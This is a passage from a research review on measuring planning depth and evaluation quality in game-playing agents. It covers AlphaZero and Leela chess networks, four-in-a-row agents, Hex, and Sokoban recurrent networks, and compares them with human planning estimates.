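If the estimates were too high but rose steadily with the true depths, researchers could correct them. But if agents that look one ply and six plies ahead both got estimates of about five plies, the estimates would be useless for this comparison.

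The test should also include strong networks that choose moves without search. A network that has learned from millions of searched positions may play moves that the human model can find only by looking several plies ahead. The fit would then give a large planning depth to an agent that had not searched. This result would strengthen the same doubt about the human estimates.

Van Opheusden and colleagues did not run an equivalent check because of the computing time, but that would be more manageable for a small group of agents. At an hour per fit, 30 agents would take a little over a day and all 497 would take about three weeks. Strong agents might take longer to fit if they play moves that the model rarely makes, because inverse binomial sampling needs 1,000 runs on average for a move that the model makes once in 1,000.

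Nobody appears to have published this test for AlphaZero-type agents. The gem-collecting study, *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, is a precedent for measuring planning depth by comparison with players of known depth.

The nearest attempt with AI systems is *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, which fitted variants of the human model to language models' moves in four-in-a-row and checked whether the fitting procedure could tell the variants apart. But the variants took the search tree from the models' written reasoning, so the study did not infer depth from moves alone. It also compared two different measures of depth, the language models' deepest branches, which averaged 1.78 plies, and the depth inferred for people, which was four to six plies. Using the deepest branch favours the language models, which makes the gap more convincing,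 although the human estimate may be too high.

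## Measuring how good an agent's evaluations are

Searching deeply does little for an agent that misjudges the positions it reaches. An AlphaZero-type network outputs a value estimate and a policy for any position, so its judgement can be read directly. For people, researchers have to infer it from moves or ask for ratings. In four-in-a-row they can also look up the correct answers, which makes the measurement simple, though interpreting the result takes more care.

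### Comparing the network with the right answers

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take the probe positions and write each game-theoretic value from the point of view of the player to move.
2. Run the network once on each position, without search, and record its value estimate and its policy.
3. Correlate the value estimates with the game-theoretic values. This gives the value quality.
4. Work out from the game-theoretic values what a perfect policy would be, and correlate the agent's policy with it. This gives the policy quality.

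The point of view matters because AlphaZero's value estimate describes the prospects of the player to move, while a positive V in the human model always favours Black. Without converting between them, good estimates would correlate positively with the true values when Black is to move and negatively when White is. Over a balanced set of positions, the two would roughly cancel, and even an excellent network would show a correlation near zero.

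Policy quality also depends on how researchers define a perfect policy. A simple definition divides the probability equally among the moves that keep the best available result. Suppose a player has four legal moves, of which A and B win, C draws and D loses. The perfect policy gives A and B half each. Two invented agents show how the correlation behaves:

| | A (wins) | B (wins) | C (draws) | D (loses) | Correlation with the perfect policy |
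|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | |
| Agent 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Agent 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Agent 1 always wins but has a correlation of only 0.58, because it ignores a second move that is just as good. Agent 2 has a perfect correlation although it puts 40% of its probability on moves that give up the win. If every legal move leads to the same result, the perfect policy gives each move the same probability and the correlation is undefined, so researchers have to leave such positions out or pool moves from many positions. A study should report which it did.

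### Setting the agents beside people

Zheng and colleagues studied 497 four-in-a-row agents and found that both value quality and policy quality rose during training. Human value quality, which van Opheusden and colleagues call heuristic quality, was about 0.5 and changed little with practice.

No choice of weights for its five features would make the human model agree perfectly with the game-theoretic values. The agent's network has no such limit, so the figure of 0.5 is not simply a score for an agent to beat.

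Another difference favours the people. Human value quality leaves out the noise the model adds to every estimate and the patterns it overlooks, while the agent's figure includes every error its network makes. Yet the noise and the overlooked patterns are both meant to describe how people judge a position. If V had a standard deviation of 2 across the probe positions, the noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.45, and the overlooked patterns would reduce it further.

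Researchers can deal with both problems. They can run the fitted human model with its noise and oversights switched on and correlate its estimates with the true values. They can also fit the five human features to the agent's value estimates and calculate the value quality of the fitted function, so that the agent's score has the same upper limit as the human model's.

There is no figure for human policy quality, because the human model has no policy. The network that Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained to predict the moves of app users could serve as a policy for the group. But it predicts the moves people play after thinking, while an agent's policy comes before its search.

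### What a correlation hides

Suppose five positions have the true values 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1, and a network estimates them at 0.6, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.6. The correlation is 0.98. Dividing every estimate by ten leaves the correlation at 0.98, because it measures only how consistently the estimates rise and fall with the true values.

An agent that plays the move with the highest estimate, without search, would choose the same moves in both cases, but a tree search would not, because it adds each move's average value to an exploration bonus that does not shrink with the estimates. Suppose move A wins and move B only draws, but the policy gives B a probability of 0.7 and A only 0.3. The network estimates A at 0.6 and B at 0, however often the search visits them. With the scoring rule from the previous section, A gets about 87 of the first 100 passes and the agent plays it.

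Dividing the estimates by ten reduces A's advantage over B to only 0.06. The bonus then dominates, and A gets about 42 passes against 58 for B, so the agent plays B and gives up the win. A would take the lead only after roughly 280 passes. The two agents' values and policies are equally good, but the one with the smaller estimates plays worse. Some programs, including MuZero in Atari games, rescale the values in the tree to fill a fixed range, which removes much of this effect.

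The average squared error does differ, at 0.21 for the original estimates and 0.72 for the small ones. But a large error doesn't always mean that the network predicts badly. Training moves the value estimate towards the results of the agent's own games, and an unskilled agent often fails to win a won position. If it wins 70% of the time from such a position and loses the rest, the accurate prediction is 0.4, while the game-theoretic value is 1. Small estimates early in training may therefore be accurate predictions of the agent's own results.

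A correlation over probe positions also compares positions from different games, or from different stages of one game. Telling an overwhelming position from a hopeless one is easy and raises the correlation, but a search mostly has to compare positions that are one move apart and share nearly all their pieces. Researchers could test this more directly by having the network evaluate the positions after every legal move from each probe position, then counting how often the highest estimate belongs to a move that keeps the best result. They would have to exclude probe positions where every move leads to the same result.

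### Won positions that all look alike

A study of the board game Hex shows that even perfectly accurate estimates can lead to odd moves. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on the board, and the first to connect their own two sides with a chain of pieces wins. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined a strong AlphaZero-type agent on a 9-by-9 board.

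In one position from the agent's games against itself, Black has a guaranteed win. Bridges connect its groups to each other and to both edges. A bridge is a link with two empty cells, so if White fills one, Black fills the other. Six moves bring the end of the game closer, and a seventh does nothing useful. The value estimates for most moves are above 0.98. When Lovering and colleagues let the agent continue from this position 100 times, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of them.

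The cause is the training target, which is +1 for a win however long it takes. The game-theoretic value of all these moves is also +1, so the flat estimates are correct. Because the values don't differ, the search follows the policy and its own exploration bonus. In Hex the delay doesn't change the result, because the board fills up and Black wins anyway. In chess, a player who kept choosing won positions without making progress could end up with a draw, since a player can claim one after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

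An observer would think that a person who made a needless move instead of winning immediately had overlooked the win, but judging the agent the same way would understate its skill. Lovering and colleagues avoided this by building test boards on which the opponent wins unless the agent finds the right reply. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the useful connecting patterns. It passed less often on boards without such a threat, which the researchers attribute to the agent taking a longer route to victory.

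The same question applies to the four-in-a-row puzzles that AlphaZero-type agents failed, since a puzzle that accepts only the fastest win would count a harmless delay as a failure. The reported failure rate also more than doubled between versions of the study. *Limitations in planning abilities in AlphaZero* (Lin, Lake and Ma, 2024), the earlier version, put it at 45%, and the later version put it at 93%. Either figure is therefore weak evidence about AlphaZero-type agents in general, and citations should specify the agent and puzzles tested.

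### Which ability makes an agent strong?

Stronger agents tend to have better value estimates, better policies and deeper search trees. To separate these effects, the study of 497 agents used a regression, which predicts playing strength from all three at once and gives each a weight. Policy quality had a weight of 0.92 and search depth 0.09, while value quality had no significant weight.

It would be easy to conclude that value estimates hardly matter. The trouble is that the three measures correlate strongly with one another, since all of them improve as training goes on, and a regression then has very little to distinguish them by. With just two measures on a common scale, the weight of policy quality is

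(r<sub>SP</sub> − r<sub>SV</sub> × r<sub>PV</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>PV</sub>²)

where r<sub>SP</sub> is the correlation of strength with policy quality, r<sub>SV</sub> that of strength with value quality, and r<sub>PV</sub> that of the two qualities with each other. When r<sub>PV</sub> is close to 1, the formula divides one small number by another. These invented cases both have an r<sub>PV</sub> of 0.93:

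| Correlation of strength with policy quality | Correlation of strength with value quality | Weight of policy quality | Weight of value quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

A change of 0.02 in each correlation turns a lopsided result into a fairly even one, and even a different choice of probe positions could cause a change of that size. The agents are also not all independent, because they come from only 13 training runs, and neighbouring stages of a run resemble each other.

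The policy learns to imitate the search, and the search relies on value estimates. Good value estimates early in training can therefore produce a good policy later, and even with better statistics, the regression would attribute their effect to the policy. The Hex agent's training is consistent with this. Its search began to pass the tests of connecting patterns earlier than its policy alone did, and Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a pattern before the network learns it.

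Training links the quality of an agent's value network to that of its policy network. Experiments on the four-in-a-row agents broke this link by swapping one of the two networks for its counterpart from another stage of training, so that an early value network guided the search together with a late policy, or the reverse. If the late policy brought most of the late agent's strength with it, whatever the value network, then policy quality would matter most during play. Value estimates could still be important in training, because the late policy learned from searches that used them.

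Swaps are also biased, because a late policy leads the search into positions from strong play that an early value network has rarely seen. The value network's estimates may be worse there than in the positions it trained on, and the mixed agent's play may then understate the quality of both networks. Measuring the quality of the value estimates on positions from the mixed agent's games would show whether this happens.

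Lin et al. changed the evaluations more directly by adding the human model's value function to both the policy and value outputs of their agent. They report a 15% improvement in puzzle accuracy, compared with 13% in the earlier version. Starting from 7%, accuracy would rise to about 22% if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 8% if it is relative. The agent evidently had not learned all the information in five simple features, but because both outputs changed at once, the experiment does not show which one had limited its accuracy.

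### What AlphaZero's chess evaluations rest on

Value quality measures how good a network's evaluations are but doesn't show how the network produces them. Chess players have names for hundreds of features of a position, and researchers have looked for those features inside AlphaZero's network.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* uses linear probes to predict features of a chess position from the network's activations, the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 layers computes for the position. A probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with weights adjusted to predict a feature as well as possible. Some features were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops, and others were complicated, such as the score that the chess program Stockfish 8 gives the position. The researchers took the positions from human games and tested each probe on positions it had not trained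 on.

After about 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer or later could account for more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. This correlation isn't comparable with the human value quality of about 0.5, because Stockfish's score is itself only an estimate and the probe uses the network's intermediate layers instead of its final output. Many features became predictable at about the same time, from around 32,000 steps, although the network had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human ways of thinking about chess.

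The researchers then asked how far human features explain the value estimate itself. They fitted

v ≈ tanh(w<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + … + b)

where each c is a feature, each w its weight, and b a constant. The weighted sum resembles the value function in the human model of four-in-a-row, and tanh squeezes it into the range of AlphaZero's value estimates, from −1 to 1. With the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as the only features, the weights settled near the values that chess books teach beginners by about 128,000 steps. When the features were broader, material came first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to count from about 32,000 steps.

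Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached a similar account by looking at 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero, before he saw any of these measurements. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, the one at 32,000 valued them soundly, and the one at 64,000 had improved mainly at judging king safety. The agreement makes it less likely that the order is an artefact of the fitting method.

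Among the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score, the probe was too favourable to White in 12. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out the rest of an exchange because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the recapture or the capture to come.

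This complicates any comparison of judgement before search. An evaluation that works with one kind of search may look poor without it. Neither the network nor a person given five seconds to look at a position is tuned to the same kind of search as Stockfish. Researchers who compare how well programs evaluate positions should either avoid positions in the middle of an exchange or report them separately.

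The search for human features had a more mixed result in four-in-a-row than in chess. Lin et al. found that the agents' self-taught strategies lacked certain features that matter to people, so they tried adding the human value function. The chess network is much larger than four-in-a-row requires, and a feature can be missing because an agent wins its own games without it, so the contrast need not mean that AlphaZero-type agents learn human features only in chess.

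### What a probe cannot prove

A probe that seems to extract a feature from an agent's activations may be extracting something that merely accompanies the feature. In four-in-a-row, positions with three in a row tend to come later in the game, so a probe that had only learned to detect how full the board is would identify them better than chance. Testing the probe on positions with the same number of pieces would reveal this. Lovering and colleagues matched the number of pieces on their Hex boards, and also trained each probe on boards with shuffled cells to measure how much of its accuracy did not depend on the game's structure.

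The chess researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers for comparison. Piece counts can be read from the raw board, so finding them deep in the network doesn't show that the network computed them. A low score is also hard to interpret. A probe for "threats" may fail because the network doesn't represent threats, because it spreads them over more activations than the probe can use, or because it rates their seriousness differently from Stockfish.

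Some features are harder to find in a network's later layers. In AlphaZero, probes for threats and for differences in material worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the same pattern in a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with 50 to 65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. For AlphaZero, the researchers suggest instead that the network uses the information in an intermediate calculation and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

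The largest gap is that a network can represent a feature without using it to evaluate positions. Researchers can test for use by changing the feature in a position and checking whether the evaluation changes, but changing one chess feature often changes others. For example, if a queen can't move because it shields its king from attack, a researcher can't make that queen safe from capture without also changing whether the king is in check. Researchers can instead alter the activations that seem to encode the feature, which tests whether the network uses them. However, a large alteration may put the network in a state that no real position produces, and its output is then weak evidence of how it evaluates real positions.

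Testing how an agent plays gives more direct evidence of whether it uses the patterns encoded in its activations. The Hex agent's activations encoded patterns of useless cells less clearly than other patterns, and the agent still filled such cells in 25% of the tests. These results are consistent, but Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board causes a mistake on that board.

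### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only the features that people think to look for, and the human model of four-in-a-row has the same limit. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead started from AlphaZero's chess network and looked for concepts that nobody had named.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" describes a search for concepts in AlphaZero's activations. For a given position, it compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse one. A weighted sum of activations that was higher along the preferred line became a candidate concept. Candidates were kept only if they were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on examples of it, chose better moves in other examples. It was new if it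 could be reconstructed more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from those on human games.

Schut and colleagues also strengthened concepts inside the network and checked whether its moves changed accordingly. This tests whether the network uses the concepts it represents, which an ordinary probe does not.

Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and solved new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new ones. Part of the gain may come from luck, since there were so few players and positions, or from getting used to an unfamiliar type of puzzle. The experiment is still stronger evidence than a probe that the concepts mean something in chess, because an accidental pattern in the network's activations would be unlikely to help a person find good moves.

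The concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero are closer to templates than to chunks, because templates connect a pattern with plans and a judgement of who stands better. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces, which chess players show they know by rebuilding it from memory. The AlphaZero concepts come from the difference between two lines of play, and may not correspond to any particular arrangement of pieces. A memory test could check the connection. If the grandmasters stored a concept as a pattern, they should rebuild positions that contain it more accurately after learning it than before, and rebuild other positions no better.

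## Looking for planning inside a network that plays without search

Some networks play chess better than almost all people without using search, so there is no search tree to measure. They may recognise familiar patterns, as strong human players mostly do according to chunking theory, or they may look ahead through internal calculations that nobody programmed. Researchers have tried to find out by reading, replacing and deleting the numbers a network computes while choosing a move.

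### How strong these networks are

The agent that reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs is a transformer with 270 million parameters. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it to predict Stockfish's estimates for 15 billion moves from human games. It scores each legal move separately and plays the one with the highest score, so a decision takes about 30 passes through the network. Ruoss and colleagues described its play against people as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because the evidence from games against people comes almost entirely from online blitz and nobody has tested such a network at classical time limits.

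Newer networks are stronger and need only one pass. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had played with search. On the scale that puts the older agent at 2299, the new network reaches 2374 when it plays the move its policy rates highest. It reaches 2466 when it evaluates the position after every legal move, an explicit one-ply look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues call it the strongest network of this kind. Their further training raised its rating by about 17 points at best.

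The network was also tested on puzzles with a forced checkmate. It solved a puzzle only if every move it chose kept the forced mate. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often it finds the correct first move. The estimate assumes that once the network has played a correct move in a mate in five, for example, the rest is as hard as an average mate in four.

| Mate in | Plies to mate | Puzzles solved | Estimated success on the first move |
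|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75% |

A network that looks ahead a limited distance would show this decline, but so would one that relies on recognition, if patterns leading to a distant mate are rarer or harder to learn.

Remembering whole positions can't explain such results, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used were in their training data. But recognition doesn't require having seen the whole position, since a chunk is only a group of pieces. Ruoss and colleagues also compared networks of equal size with different numbers of layers. Those with 8, 16 or 32 layers solved about 80% of a set of puzzles, and those with 2 or 4 layers solved 55% and 41%. More layers allow more successive steps of calculation, which look-ahead would need,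 but they also allow a network to recognise more complicated patterns.

### Choosing positions where look-ahead should matter

The best-known evidence comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied the policy of an older Leela network, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without search. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and its score for a move depends only on the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves on the squares they involve.

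In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should contain information about the rook's move on ply 3 that helps it choose the knight's move on ply 1.

Most chess positions don't need such a calculation, so Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles with a single winning move and kept those that met three conditions:

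- Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%.
- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of those moves more than 10%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's best reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

Filtering left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. This was true of 47% of the puzzles before filtering.

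### Swapping activations between two positions

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another position and measures how much the output changes. Jenner and colleagues used it to find out which squares the choice of move depends on:

1. They made many copies of each puzzle with one small change, such as an added pawn or a piece on a different square.
2. They chose a copy in which Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10%, while the smaller network's output hardly changed. The change therefore mattered for a reason that the weaker network missed.
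3. They ran Leela on the changed copy and saved its activations.
4. They ran Leela on the original puzzle, but at one layer they replaced the activations of one square with the saved ones.
5. They recorded how far the log odds of the winning move fell, and repeated this for every square and layer.

The log odds of a move with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). A fall of 1.88 in log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

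In the early layers, the square that differed between the two positions mattered most, since nothing else had changed yet. In the last layers, the landing square of ply 1 mattered most, because the network reads the move's score there. In between, the landing square of ply 3 stood out. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

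The opponent's reply on ply 2 had no comparable effect. This is surprising because a search depends on the opponent's replies, as in the two-move tree, where White had a strong answer to move A. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the player's winning move look worse. Positions with a tempting move that fails to a strong reply would be a better test. If the network accounts for the reply, replacing the activations on the reply's square should make the network more likely to choose the tempting move.

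### Following information between squares

The network is a transformer that passes information between squares through attention heads. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much one square receives from another. Jenner and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time. Replacing the output of head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had by far the largest effect.

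In 29.8% of the puzzles, the attention head's largest weight linked the landing square of ply 3 to the landing square of ply 1. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The choice of move therefore depends on information carried by this link, at least in a minority of the puzzles.

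Other heads appear to work out what a piece could do from a given square. Jenner and colleagues found that the weights of 78 of the 360 heads follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In the example, the rook is not yet on h4, so the network can find the checkmate only by considering what a rook would attack from there. The researchers blocked information leaving the landing square of ply 3, only in heads for the type of piece that would move there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

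### Reading off a later move

The third test asked whether the activations reveal what ply 3 will be. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that takes the landing square of Leela's first move and gives every square y on the board a score:

score(y) = (U h<sub>y</sub>) · (V h<sub>1</sub>)

Here h<sub>y</sub> is the activations of square y, and h<sub>1</sub> is those of the landing square of ply 1. The probe learns the weight matrices U and V from 70% of the puzzles, and predicts that ply 3 will land on the square with the highest score. The probe's score has the same form as the calculation that sets an attention weight, because the researchers designed the probe after studying L12H12.

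On the remaining puzzles, the probe used the activations after layer 12 to predict the square where the piece lands, and it was right 92% of the time. A probe on an untrained copy of the network was right 15% of the time, and guessing among the 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time. The probe's 92% accuracy therefore depended on what the network had learned in training. A second probe predicts the square where the piece starts.

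The choice of puzzles also affects this figure. Leela had solved all of them, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so the probe had one clear line to find. In an ordinary position with several good replies, the move at ply 3 depends on which one the opponent chooses, and no probe could predict it as reliably.

### Later plies and other lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same tests to plies 5 and 7 in the same network. Replacing the activations on the landing square of ply 5 usually affected the choice of the first move. The effect was small for ply 7, and a probe predicted the ply 7 landing square only slightly better than a probe on a network with random weights. Cruz suggests that ply 7 is close to the limit of what the network can consider.

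How much a later ply mattered depended strongly on which squares the moves shared. In a sequence of three plies by the player, the opponent and the player again, the third mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It mattered less when all three moves went to different squares, and least when the player recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The order was the same for plies 3 and 5, and roughly the same for ply 7. Cruz concludes that the network applies one general mechanism at different distances.

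L12H12 had the most effect in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head in the same layer had more effect in other positions. L12H12 also linked ply 3 to ply 1 in some puzzles where Leela chose a different move, as long as the moves shared squares in the right way. The head therefore seems more like a detector for a type of exchange than a record of the network's planned moves.

Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play per puzzle, whereas a search compares several. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which Leela gave substantial probability to two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million qualified. Replacing the activations on the square where one line's third ply lands often made the other line's first move more likely.

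This is good evidence that the network represents both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the others. The same result would appear if the network scored each line separately.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found signs of such separate scoring in a newer Leela network, the one in the checkmate table. They broke its calculations into many small features and identified those that most affected each candidate move. The network's two favourite moves shared only about 7% of these features on average, and 1.6% when the network clearly preferred one of them. They also report finding, in one example position, the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described.

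### Finding the winning move and playing another

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests what the older Leela network would play if it stopped early, by switching off the contributions of the later layers and reading a move from what remains. In a tournament between these shortened versions, the network's strength was 1082 Elo after layer 10, 1356 after layer 12 and 2268 at the end. Its strength rose quickly from about the point where L12H12 passes on information about ply 3. Other things also change in those layers, so the timing alone doesn't show that look-ahead caused the improvement.

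The paper repeated the three tests on 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer found the winning move but the full network played another. The landing square of ply 3 and the link in L12H12 again mattered unusually much. A probe predicted the landing square of ply 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. The look-ahead apparently still worked, but its result did not decide the move.

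The winning line gives up material in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers then shifted the activations near the end of the network in a direction that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more but lost 129 that the network had solved before, so giving weight to those threats does sometimes help.

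These mistakes do not seem to come from bad training targets. The researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits. The preference for safe moves probably comes from ordinary positions, where it is usually right, and carries over to unusual ones.

Lin and colleagues examined a similar failure in the newer network. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29% and a different capture 36%. It seemed to give too much weight to the protection provided by one of White's own pawns. When that pawn was removed, the probability of the checkmate rose to 92%. The network solves 99.9% of mates in one, but this failure shows that it doesn't simply check every move to see whether it wins.

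Recorded moves would understate the look-ahead in both networks. They would also understate the look-ahead of a person who calculated a sacrifice but was too nervous to play it, though a thinking-aloud protocol might include the calculation.

### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest descriptions of planning inside a network come from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied recurrent networks that play Sokoban. These networks keep an internal state from one step to the next, so they can continue a calculation over several steps. They learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a model of how their actions change the board.

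Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found activations that predict the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance and influence them. The plan in these activations became longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walked in circles, which gave the network more time to calculate before it touched a box. The researchers showed that training rewarded this behavior. This pacing resembles human thinking time more closely than anything in an agent that runs a fixed number of searches.

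A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes part of the mechanism. Some groups of activations each form a map of the board, where a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box in a particular direction if the box reaches that square. The network extends planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and it puts negative values on obstacles. Its weights encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game.

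*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also cites Bush and colleagues' *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as evidence that a Sokoban agent makes plans that affect its actions. An appendix to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists features of such planning. The agent represents the consequences of its actions several steps ahead, refines its plan with more computation, replaces a route that is blocked or worse than another, and can extend several partial plans at once.

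The evidence for Leela covers only part of this list. The network represents later moves, and Cruz found traces of two lines at once, but nobody has shown it replacing one plan with a better one. It also has only 15 layers for each decision, whereas a Sokoban agent can gain time to compute by walking in circles. Sokoban also has no opponent, so planning there doesn't require predicting another player's moves.

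### Could learned habits produce the same results?

Activation patching and the attention-head experiments suggest that the network uses information about later moves, which a probe alone could not show. But the network may use this information without calculating how the game would continue.

Suppose the network has learned from many games that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4 and the black king has no escape. It could store the whole arrangement as one pattern, much like a template in a human player's memory. The activations of h4 would affect the choice of knight move, an attention head would link h4 to g6, and a probe could read off the rook's move. All three tests would succeed even though the network had only recognised a pattern that includes a likely continuation.

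Learning without a model of the game can produce habits that look like planning, because it strengthens whatever led to good results. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025) reports that agents trained this way can behave as if they were planning, even without explicit memory modules. Leela's training makes it harder to tell whether the network plans, since it learned to imitate moves that an earlier version had found by searching. This training should produce moves that look like the result of a search, whether or not the network learned to search.

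Simple habits don't easily explain some of the results. In the patching experiment, one small change to the position altered the right move, and Leela responded to the change but the smaller network did not. The heads that follow the moves of particular pieces also suggest that the network combines general knowledge of the rules with a specific square. A large enough collection of detailed patterns could still produce these results, and Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

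Testing networks in unfamiliar conditions would better distinguish planning from memorisation. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that their Sokoban network could handle puzzles much larger than those it had trained on, which memorised routes would not explain. Cruz proposes testing chess networks on slightly changed rules. If a network could still find a three-ply combination after brief training on a new way for knights to move, it would be hard to argue that it had memorised the combination.

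Researchers could also run the three tests on networks whose methods they already know. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a chess network to predict future positions, and it played better than their networks without search. The tests should detect look-ahead in that network and find much less in one that learned only to judge positions from simple features. Without this comparison, it is hard to know how often the tests report look-ahead where there is none.

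### Why "seven moves ahead" is not a planning depth of seven

Cruz's "seven moves" are plies, counted from the move the network is about to choose, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. Chess players who speak of seven moves ahead usually mean seven by each side, or about 14 plies.

Even as a number of plies, seven isn't comparable to the four to six plies that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people. Their figure is an average planning depth over thousands of positions from ordinary games, while seven is the furthest ply at which Cruz could detect any effect, in puzzles chosen because the network solves them and a weaker one doesn't. Seven is more like the length of the longest line a player mentions while thinking aloud, which was a poor guide to skill in Gobet's experiment.

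The line also has hardly any branches, because the puzzles have one winning move for the player and a fairly obvious reply for the opponent. Following it for seven plies means considering seven positions, whereas three sensible moves for each side at every ply would give 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 lines. Nobody has shown that the Leela network assigns a value to the position at the end of its line and passes that value back to earlier positions, as the model of human four-in-a-row play does.

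A fairer comparison would use ordinary positions. Researchers could let the network play both sides from each position to find the line it expects, then record the furthest ply whose landing square affects the first move more than unrelated squares do. If no later ply did, the position would count as one ply. The average would probably be well below seven, since most positions don't need a long calculation. This average would still measure something different from human planning depth, which is estimated by fitting a model to people's moves.

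## Comparing the search that people and language models put into words

Researchers can study a chess network such as Leela only through its activations, but many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text resembles the think-aloud protocols that de Groot collected from chess players, and researchers can count the plies in it in much the same way. They can also delete part of a language model's reasoning, have the model choose again and see whether the move changes, which they can't do with a person.

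### From written reasoning to a search tree

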